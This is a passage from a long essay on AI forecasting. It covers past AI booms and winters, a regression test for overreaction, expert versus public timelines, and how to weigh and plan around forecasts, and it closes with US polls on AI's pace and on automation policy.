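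Broken promises explain only part of the 1970s cuts. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify cutting funding for one laboratory in Edinburgh. The American law came from Vietnam War-era concern that the military had too much power over university research. Haigh also doubts that the field as a whole suffered. Membership of the main AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, so the cuts may have hurt mainly a few elite laboratories.

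*A brief history of AI* (2021) blames both hype from the media and the public and false predictions by experts. The funding record fits the second explanation better. As the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains, AI in the United States grew largely on public money, most of it from the defense research agency DARPA. A handful of officials therefore mattered far more than public opinion, and they relied on what researchers told them. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that his colleagues felt unable to promise DARPA less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more.

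The 1980s boom followed a similar course. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with expert systems, campaigned for massive government investment and warned that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing. He also co-founded three companies. DARPA then sold its Strategic Computing program to Congress by promising military applications.

Expert systems had real successes. The computer maker DEC said that its XCON system and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that many.

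Public enthusiasm may have made the boom bigger, since politicians in the 1980s were responding to a widespread belief that computers would transform the economy. But a more skeptical public would not have made expert systems cheaper to maintain. Researchers who denounced hype in the 1980s seem to have understood this. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) attributes their fear to raised expectations among government, military and industrial funders. Senator (2026) also concludes in *Implications for AI Research* that researchers should be careful about their own claims.

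High hopes are not always wrong, though. Senator writes that a boom can end in disillusionment, in a gradual return to realism, or in an "explosion", when a technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did. People can also overreact to disappointment. In a leading AI textbook of 1983, Elaine Rich dismissed in two sentences the idea of learning with networks that start out random, saying that no attempt had met "any degree of success". Such networks later became the basis of deep learning.

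### A test for overreaction

A forecaster overreacts by changing a forecast more than the new evidence justifies. Nobody can directly observe how much change is justified, but overreaction can be detected over many forecasts. If someone regularly raises forecasts too far after good news, the results will regularly fall short of those forecasts. A sound forecaster also makes errors, but their latest revision doesn't predict the direction of those errors. If it did, they could have used it to make a better forecast.

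Economists look for this pattern with a regression, which finds the line that best fits a set of past forecasts:

outcome − latest forecast = a + b × (latest forecast − earlier forecast)

The left side is the error, and the expression in parentheses is the revision. A negative b means overreaction, because raised forecasts tend to prove too high and lowered forecasts tend to prove too low. A positive b means underreaction. The constant a is any steady bias unrelated to revisions.

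The scores in the table are invented. Two forecasters, Erik and Farah, start with the same forecasts for five benchmarks and revise them after a breakthrough.

| Invented benchmark | Earlier forecast (both) | Erik's new forecast | Farah's new forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 44% | 48% |
| D | 20% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
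| E | 50% | 80% | 58% | 66% |

Erik raised his forecasts by 0, 10, 20, 20 and 30 points, and the results then differed from his new forecasts by 0, −4, −12, −10 and −14 points. The best-fitting line has a = 0 and b = −0.5, so on average he should have moved half as far. Farah raised her forecasts by 0, 3, 4, 5 and 8 points, and the results exceeded her new forecasts by the same amounts. Her b is 1, so she should have moved twice as far.

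A third forecaster might be 10 points too low both before and after the breakthrough. For that person a is 10 and b is 0, because they started with a bad forecast but responded correctly to the news. For the same reason, the benchmark forecasts that proved too low in recent years do not by themselves show that anyone underreacted.

The test also works for dates. A move from 2060 to 2047 is a revision of −13 years. If the event happened in 2053, the error would be +6 years, and the opposite signs would suggest overreaction. If it happened in 2040, the error would be −7 years, and the matching signs would suggest underreaction. But a single case is weak evidence, since a sound forecaster would sometimes miss by that much in either direction.

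Even a long list of AI forecasts may contain little independent evidence, because one general speedup can raise scores on twenty benchmarks at once. Group medians can also mislead. If half of a panel hears about an advance this month and the other half next month, the median will move twice in the same direction, and the group will seem to underreact even if every member responds correctly. Researchers therefore need repeated forecasts from the same individuals. LEAP could eventually supply them, although the Forecasting Research Institute did not repeat any questions until the eighth wave.

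Forecasters' revisions provide a rougher check before outcomes are known. A sound forecaster's successive revisions should be unrelated to each other. People who overreact tend to reverse their revisions later, while people who underreact tend to keep revising in the same direction.

### Deep learning and its critics

Deep learning became famous in 2012, when a many-layered network beat the established methods of labeling images. Walsh's AI experts nevertheless gave later dates for human-level machines than the experts polled in 2012–13, and researchers who answered surveys in both 2016 and 2019 gave later dates in 2019. The first comparison is between different groups of people and the second includes very few people, but neither suggests that researchers overreacted to deep learning.

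Critics at the time still thought expectations were too optimistic. In 2018, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning needed far more examples than people do, coped badly with situations unlike its training data, struggled with open-ended reasoning, and gave answers that were hard to trust. He wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, but believed that general intelligence would also require other techniques, especially programs that manipulate symbols according to rules.

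That same year, Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. But large language models, which Brooks now counts as the next big thing in AI, are built on the same kind of network with many more layers. The key paper behind them appeared in June 2017, three months before he called deep learning's success an isolated event.

Doubts about AI progress persisted up to the month before ChatGPT's release. In October 2022, *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) asked whether a new AI winter was coming. It pointed out that AI had largely failed to predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic, and suggested that AI might need a new scientific paradigm to handle changing situations.

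By late 2026, several of the limits critics had described were gone. Today's models can easily answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees. He wrote in 2017 that machine learning needed special code and data and a custom learning structure for each new kind of problem, but a single language model can now translate, write software and do mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can contribute to reasoning far beyond what the critics had seen. Marcus could fairly reply that people guided that work and a rule-based proof checker confirmed the result. His argument for combining methods has therefore held up better than his doubts about what deep learning could do.

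Other limits remain. Training still takes an enormous number of examples, and Brooks puts the cost of training a new model in the billions of dollars. Language models still produce made-up information. When Brooks first asked ChatGPT for programming help, its recommendations included functions that did not exist, although he reports real progress since then in specialized coding assistants. Robot hands are still far clumsier than human hands.

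The success of deep learning has misled people in both directions. Critics underestimated what it would do with language and mathematics, while the executives who promised self-driving cars by 2020 overestimated how soon better image recognition would make them common. Averaging the two errors might make the overall response look well judged, even though both groups were wrong.

### Researchers' dates after ChatGPT

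The largest recorded change in researchers' timelines came after ChatGPT's release. The AI Impacts surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues point out that the 50% date for full automation of labor moved much further, from 2164 to 2116.

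However, the expected wait fell by about 35% for both milestones, from about 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation. Researchers may have decided that AI in general was moving faster, without reconsidering what each milestone would require.

The forecasts may have moved too far after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had published GPT-3, an earlier language model with many of the same abilities, in 2020. A researcher who had followed the field closely should have found ChatGPT less surprising than a newspaper reader did, so part of the change may reflect ChatGPT's fame. HLMI also includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, and a fluent chatbot provides little direct evidence about either.

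The evidence that they moved too little is somewhat stronger. Forecasts from the summer of 2022 were far too low for AI's scores on mathematics and exams, so researchers had good reason to expect faster progress. Experts' expectations have also kept rising since then. When LEAP first asked about AI's impact by 2040, 38% of the experts who later answered again thought a "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome. Nine months later, 53% did. Superforecasters' most common answer rose from a "technology of the decade" to a "technology of the century". If experts in general had overreacted to ChatGPT, their expectations should have fallen somewhat by then. But this is only indirect evidence, because LEAP's panel is a different group answering a different question.

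Sarma and colleagues also report a much larger change among forecasters on Metaculus. For some definitions of AGI, including ones that involve robotics, their estimates fell from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025. If the forecasters are right, the researchers' 13-year revision was far too small. Sarma and colleagues argue that the evidence is stronger because surveys, forecasting sites and models of computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. That agreement supports the direction of the change more than its size, since the people behind all three follow the same news and often read one another's forecasts.

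The 2023 revision looks more like a late correction than an overreaction, at least for work done on a computer. For HLMI as a whole, the answer depends on how soon machines can do physical work, which nobody has yet been able to test.

The public seems to have reacted less than the experts. Its forecasts of AI's impact barely rose between LEAP's first and eighth waves, and its expectations of human-level AI were stable in Public First's polling. Neither result rules out a jump in late 2022, but they don't support the idea that the public's timelines swing widely with each new model.

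### Why a bigger advance can matter less

An impressive result should change a forecast only if it was more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a researcher gives a 25% chance that current methods will lead to human-level AI and a 75% chance that they won't. A new model then does something that the researcher thought 60% likely in the first case and 20% likely in the second. Because the result was three times as likely in the first case, the researcher should now consider the two possibilities equally likely. If the result had been 60% likely in both cases, then however impressive it was, the researcher's estimate should stay at 25%.

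Judging whether someone overreacted therefore requires knowing what they expected beforehand. A record score that fits an existing trend is little news to someone who had already extrapolated the trend. The same score can justify a large revision by someone who thought it was decades away, although that person is catching up with old evidence as much as responding to the new result.

A change of expectations is also more likely to be an overreaction if the advance doesn't carry over to other tasks. In 1971, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that could discuss colored blocks on a simulated table in fluent English and explain why it had moved a particular block. Researchers hoped its techniques would lead to a general understanding of language, but they did not. According to Haigh, Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue, and that the program was never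 robust even in its world of blocks. Observers could have learned more from seeing the program attempt an unfamiliar subject, even clumsily, than from a perfect conversation about blocks.

Expert systems took a lot of work to adapt to new fields. Engineers could remove the medical rules from a diagnostic program called Mycin and reuse the rest, but they had to interview new experts and write new rules for each field. Language models need much less work to move from one written task to another, so their success in one field is better evidence about the next. It is weaker evidence about robots, which need physical data that text does not contain.

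Finally, an advance may be a single jump or the start of faster progress. Suppose a measure of ability doubles every year and is ten doublings away from some milestone. A breakthrough worth two extra doublings, followed by a return to the old pace, brings the milestone forward by two years. If the doubling time instead falls to six months, the milestone comes five years sooner. Yet after the first year, the faster trend is only one doubling ahead of the old one, while the single jump is two doublings ahead. An observer who judged by the size of the gain at that point would revise the forecast more for the jump, although the faster trend should change it more.

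## Should the public adopt expert timelines, and does being told them change anything?

An expert forecast is evidence, and it should change a person's expectations in proportion to its reliability. Someone who expects human-level machines in 2039 and learns that researchers expect them in 2061 could adopt the researchers' date, move part of the way towards it, or hardly move at all. Walsh assumed that the experts deserved most of the weight. There is also a case for giving them much less, or for ignoring both expert and public forecasts and extending the trend in measured performance.

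### Deferring to people who know the obstacles

Most people can't check an expert's reasons, but they can still benefit from the conclusion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that someone who recognizes an authority should let the authority's view replace their own reasons rather than weigh it against them. If an AI researcher has already considered everything a newspaper reader knows about AI, adding the reader's hunch to the researcher's forecast will usually make it worse.

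Past forecasts give this view some support. Educated members of the public scored far below the experts and superforecasters in the XPT, and LEAP's experts have so far been more accurate than the public on FrontierMath and software tasks.

Even someone who defers this strongly should make an exception for information that the expert lacked, as the philosopher Adam Elga explains in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). It makes sense to adopt a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain, but not after seeing rain out of the window. The researchers who gave 2047 as their 50% date for human-level AI in 2023 did not know that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis three years later, so a person reading that news in December 2026 has a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat earlier than they did.

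### Knowing a field and forecasting it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a coauthor of the economic study by Karger and colleagues, spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these experts did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing. But they were hardly more accurate in their own specialties than outside them, and they were less accurate than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas.

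Tetlock's results suggest that some knowledge helps a forecaster a lot but more adds little. AI researchers might predict benchmark results better than his experts predicted political events, because they get quick feedback on benchmarks. That advantage might not extend to forecasts of human-level AI, on which they get almost no feedback.

Experts can also err in the same direction. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be 12.7% by June 2022. Many of them thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best score reached about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters. In the XPT, the experts were closer than the forecasters, but both groups again underestimated progress.

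Shared errors limit how much accuracy a survey gains by including more experts. Suppose each expert typically misses a date by 20 years. If their errors were independent, the average of 100 forecasts would typically miss by 2 years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, that average would miss by about 14 years, hardly better than the 15 years for ten experts.

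In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a non-expert can examine when judging experts: each expert's arguments, credentials, interests and past record, and how many other experts agree. Agreement counts for little if the other experts are simply following the first one.

People who discuss AI timelines defer to one another. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a forum post, recommends saying so openly and gives "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" (meaning Ajeya Cotra's) as one model answer. If twenty people reported Cotra's date as their own, a survey that included them and Cotra would count one forecast 21 times. A contributor to *Broad timelines*, another forum discussion, tries to avoid such "deference cascades" by publishing probabilities close to their own independent view. Taking other people's opinions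 into account would make the contributor's forecast more spread out and its median later.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, the forecasters with the most at stake. Academic researchers have less to gain from predicting early dates, so distrust of company leaders is a poor reason to dismiss a survey of researchers.

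### Extending the trend instead

If extrapolating past trends predicts progress as well as experts do, the public could rely on those trends instead of expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual XPT participants did not beat simple extrapolation. Sarma and colleagues note that similar extrapolations have worked reasonably well for computer chips, and that the relationship between computing power and AI performance has held over a very wide range.

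One difficulty is that a benchmark can't measure progress beyond its maximum score. On MMLU, the best scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts achieve. A straight line through those figures passes 100% during 2025, so it can't be used to predict scores after that.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, so that harder tests can measure progress once models reach top scores on easier ones. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, and extending that trend for three years gives a score of around 4.4 by October 2028. But nobody knows what score would correspond to a machine that can do every job. Turning the trend into a date for human-level AI therefore requires the kind of judgment that the method was meant to avoid.

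Trends can also change abruptly. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Someone extending that trend would have expected about 6% a year later, but OpenAI's o3 scored above 75% before the end of 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its own trend could slow down, since the method leaves out what drives the trend, or speed up if AI systems start contributing to AI research.

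Trends are the best starting point for forecasts a year or two ahead of things researchers measure often, such as the length of software tasks AI can complete. Expert judgment is more useful for milestones with no measured trend, such as when a machine could replace a nurse.

### How far to move

For a group that wants to combine its own date with the experts', John Bates and Clive Granger published a formula in 1969. It gives the weight on the experts that makes the combined forecast's typical error as small as possible:

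weight on experts = (s0² − r·s0·s1) / (s0² + s1² − 2r·s0·s1)

Here s0 is the typical size of the public's errors, s1 is the typical size of the experts' errors, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose the public typically misses by 20 years and the experts by 15, with a correlation of 0.5. The top of the fraction is 400 − 150 = 250, and the bottom is 400 + 225 − 300 = 325, so the weight is 0.77. Walsh's readers expected human-level machines in 2039, and his AI experts expected them in 2061. Moving the readers' estimate 77% of the way toward the experts' gives about 2056.

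The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Public's typical error | Experts' typical error | Correlation | Weight on experts | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 20 years | 0.5 | 0.23 | 2044 |
| 20 years | 20 years | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2050 |
| 20 years | 15 years | 0 | 0.64 | 2053 |
| 20 years | 15 years | 0.5 | 0.77 | 2056 |
| 20 years | 15 years | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2061 |

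When the experts are more accurate, a higher correlation between the two groups' errors gives the experts more weight. If both groups make much the same mistakes, the public's forecast is close to the experts' forecast with extra errors added, so there is little reason to keep any of it. Above a correlation of 0.75, the experts' weight in this example exceeds 1, and the public would have to move past the experts' date. The figures in the example are assumed, so they are not reliable enough to justify doing that.

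If the public's forecasts typically miss by 20 years and the experts' by 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined forecast typically misses by 14.4 years. The public would then lose very little accuracy by adopting the experts' date of 2061. Whether the experts really are more accurate matters much more, and nobody has measured either group's errors on human-level AI.

An individual's guess is usually less accurate than the median guess of a large group. If a person typically misses by 30 years, the other two assumptions give a weight of exactly 1, which means the person should defer completely.

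The weight depends only on the correlation and the ratio between the two errors, so the same calculation can apply to nearer dates. In LEAP's eighth wave, the public's 50% date for eight-hour software tasks was 2037 and the experts' was 2030. With a weight of 0.77 on the experts' date, the public would move to about 2032 and so expect faster progress, whereas applying the same rule in 2017 would have led people to expect slower progress.

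### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The formula assumes that neither group leans consistently early or late. If both lean the same way, no average of their forecasts will correct the error. Any average of 2039 and 2061 falls between those years, so if human-level machines arrived in 2032, every weighted average would be at least seven years too late.

Experts and the public both gave AI about a 10% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, so any weighted average of their forecasts would also have been about 10%.

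Only outside evidence, such as a measured trend or the record of past misses, can reveal an error that experts and the public share. If forecasts of a benchmark score have been 10 points too low year after year, it is reasonable to add 10 points to the next one. Such a correction is much harder to apply to forecasts of human-level AI.

### Which date to prepare for

The date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening can be the wrong one to plan by, even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose a city wants a retraining program to be ready when machines take over an occupation. Each year the program is ready too early costs $1 million, and each year it is late costs $3 million.

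The planners can ask whether to delay the opening by another year. The delay costs $3 million if the machines have arrived by then and saves $1 million if they have not. If *p* is the probability that they have arrived, delay is worthwhile when 3*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is below 25%. The program should therefore be ready by the date when the probability of arrival reaches 25%.

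If preparing late does *k* times as much harm per year as preparing early, the date to prepare for is the one by which the forecast event has a 1/(1 + *k*) chance of having happened. The 50% date is right only when the two errors are equally harmful. If being late is nine times as harmful, the 10% date is right.

LEAP's experts put the overall 50% date for AGI in about 2058, but their answers imply a 25% date of about 2042. If being late were three times as bad as being early, a government would need to plan for the earlier date, and planning for 2058 would be 16 years too late. If its preparations took ten years, it would have to begin in about 2032.

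The choice of date matters even more for full automation of labor. According to *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post that analyzes expert surveys, the median expert gives it a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. People who accept this forecast should prepare for 2048 if being late would be four times as bad for them as being early, and for 2103 if the reverse is true.

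The spread of a forecast matters for the same reason. Ana and Ben, the two imaginary forecasters, share a 50% date of 2045, but Ana's 25% date is about 2036 and Ben's is about 2042.

The rule also shows when not to prepare. If someone gives a milestone only a 15% chance of ever happening, preparations that are worth their cost only at a 25% chance or higher are not worth making. People rarely have to commit to one date, though. They can begin with cheap steps and add expensive ones as the evidence becomes clearer.

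### Costs for workers, students and governments

The value of *k* depends on who is planning and what the preparation costs.

| | Expecting automation too early | Expecting automation too late |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Leaves a job that would have lasted, or pays for training too soon | Loses the job without savings or a second skill |
| Student | Avoids a profession that would have provided decades of work | Spends years and borrowed money on a skill that is losing its value |
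| Government | Raises taxes for programs that few people need yet | Has to build programs in a hurry while people are losing their jobs |

A worker loses little by taking an evening course that proves unnecessary, so even a small chance of losing the job may justify one. Quitting to retrain full time risks much more, so the worker should want a higher probability of job loss before doing it. Age also matters, because a 62-year-old has less to lose from automation in 2035 than a 35-year-old with a mortgage.

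A student may not need to decide whether the public's date or the experts' is right. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 graduates in 2030. That leaves nine years of work if machines take over the profession in 2039, or 31 years if they take over in 2061. A degree that pays for itself in eight years is worthwhile either way, although a ten-year training program might not be. The relevant forecast is the one for that profession, which may differ by decades from the one for human-level AI.

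Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast how six policies would affect the US economy by 2030. One policy was retraining support of up to $25,000 a year, for up to two years, for workers displaced from industries at high risk of automation. The economists expected it to raise annual growth by 0.1 percentage points and the share of adults in the labor force by 0.5 points, even without assuming rapid AI progress. If that is right, a government loses nothing by starting such a program early, and it does not need to know when human-level AI will arrive.

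There is also some direct evidence that such programs work. Karger and colleagues cite a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The program shortened participants' unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised their total earnings by more than $18,000.

Governments have more reason to wait for stronger evidence before adopting a universal basic income. The version in the survey would pay every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% sales tax. Economists expected it to lower labor force participation by two percentage points, with or without rapid AI progress. A government that adopted it decades before machines replaced many workers would have lower participation throughout those decades.

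### What happens when people read a timeline

All this advice assumes that people who learn of a forecast will act on it. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, who ran the 2018 survey of the American public with Allan Dafoe, tested this assumption in an experiment with 2,440 US adults. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes their article in *The Journal of Politics*.

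In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted job losses from "transformative AI", and each was given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The text described advances in machine learning and robotics that could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The fourth group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and rated how worried they were. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

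Shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss or support for the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a timeline, they found somewhat more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy views. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a UC Merced news report, says that readers also expected automation slightly sooner, though not by a meaningful amount.

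Only the 2060 version significantly raised worry compared with no timeline. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found a distant date more believable than a claim of imminent upheaval. The result could also be chance, since one of three similar comparisons can easily reach statistical significance while the others fall just short.

Another possible explanation is that participants already expected AGI by the early dates. In the Sentience Institute's survey the year before, the median American adult expected it within two years. Participants who believed that would have learned nothing from a forecast of 2026. But they should have found a forecast of 2060 reassuring, and there is no sign that participants did.

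The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of eight percentage points in support for a policy, but not three or four.

Participants read a single text with a single date. Menon and Zhang did not test whether people trusted the experts, and they could not follow anyone over time. A forecast might have more effect if it gave probabilities and reasons, or if people heard it repeatedly from sources they trusted. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change public expectations by announcing what experts think, whether to calm people with late dates, as Walsh wishes to, or to win support for new policies with early ones, as some campaigns try to.

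### Similar forecasts, different policies

Even if the public adopted expert timelines, it might not support the policies experts prefer. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The four groups gave similar average chances, from 55% to 62%, of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The table shows how many in each group wanted each policy.

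| Policy | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Federal "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
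| Guaranteed federal job | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

There were so few specialists and superforecasters that differences of ten points between those groups could be due to chance. The gap between economists and the public on guaranteed jobs is far too large to be due to chance. It also cannot come from different expectations about the pace of AI, because the two groups' forecasts differed by only two points.

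Different expectations about AI's effect on workers explain little more. In the rapid scenario, the AI specialists forecast 8% unemployment in 2050 and the economists 6%. The specialists also expected workers to receive 40% of national income, compared with the economists' 45%. They were more supportive than the economists of guaranteed jobs, but not of a universal basic income. Economists who opposed the basic income mostly worried that people would work less and that the sales tax would slow the economy. A better AI forecast would not change these beliefs about policy.

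The results are group averages, so they don't show whether an individual who expects faster progress also wants different policies. Respondents reported their support for policies without being asked to assume any particular scenario. Some wrote that a universal basic income would become inevitable if progress were rapid.

### Wanting slower AI and expecting slower AI

Polls about the speed of AI often measure how fast people want it to develop, and news reports can easily present the results as forecasts. A person who expects human-level AI in 2060 may still think it is coming too fast, because they believe society will need until 2100 to prepare. Someone else may expect it in 2030 and wish it would come sooner.

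Most Americans seem to want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the polling center AP-NORC, conducted from September 24 to 28. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter said the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same overall share, 63%, in February. AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem between the two polls, but this seems to have had little effect on opinion.

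CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 47% said that companies should slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Together these make 77%, which is higher than AP-NORC's 64%, but the questions were different, so this is not evidence that opposition was growing. Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

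None of these answers contains a date, and people can want AI to slow down while doubting that it will soon do much of what experts predict.

Another common question, whether AI is moving faster than people expected, comes closer to measuring expectations. A slight majority said yes in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI was progressing too quickly and 51% said it was progressing faster than they had expected (Çelebi, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, 2026). At least 20% of respondents must therefore have thought AI was moving too quickly but not faster than they had expected.

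If people remember their earlier expectations correctly, about half of Americans had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. But memory is unreliable, and a person who had never thought about the pace of AI may still say that it surprised them. A better test would be to ask the same people every year for forecasts with specific dates and compare their answers with what happened.
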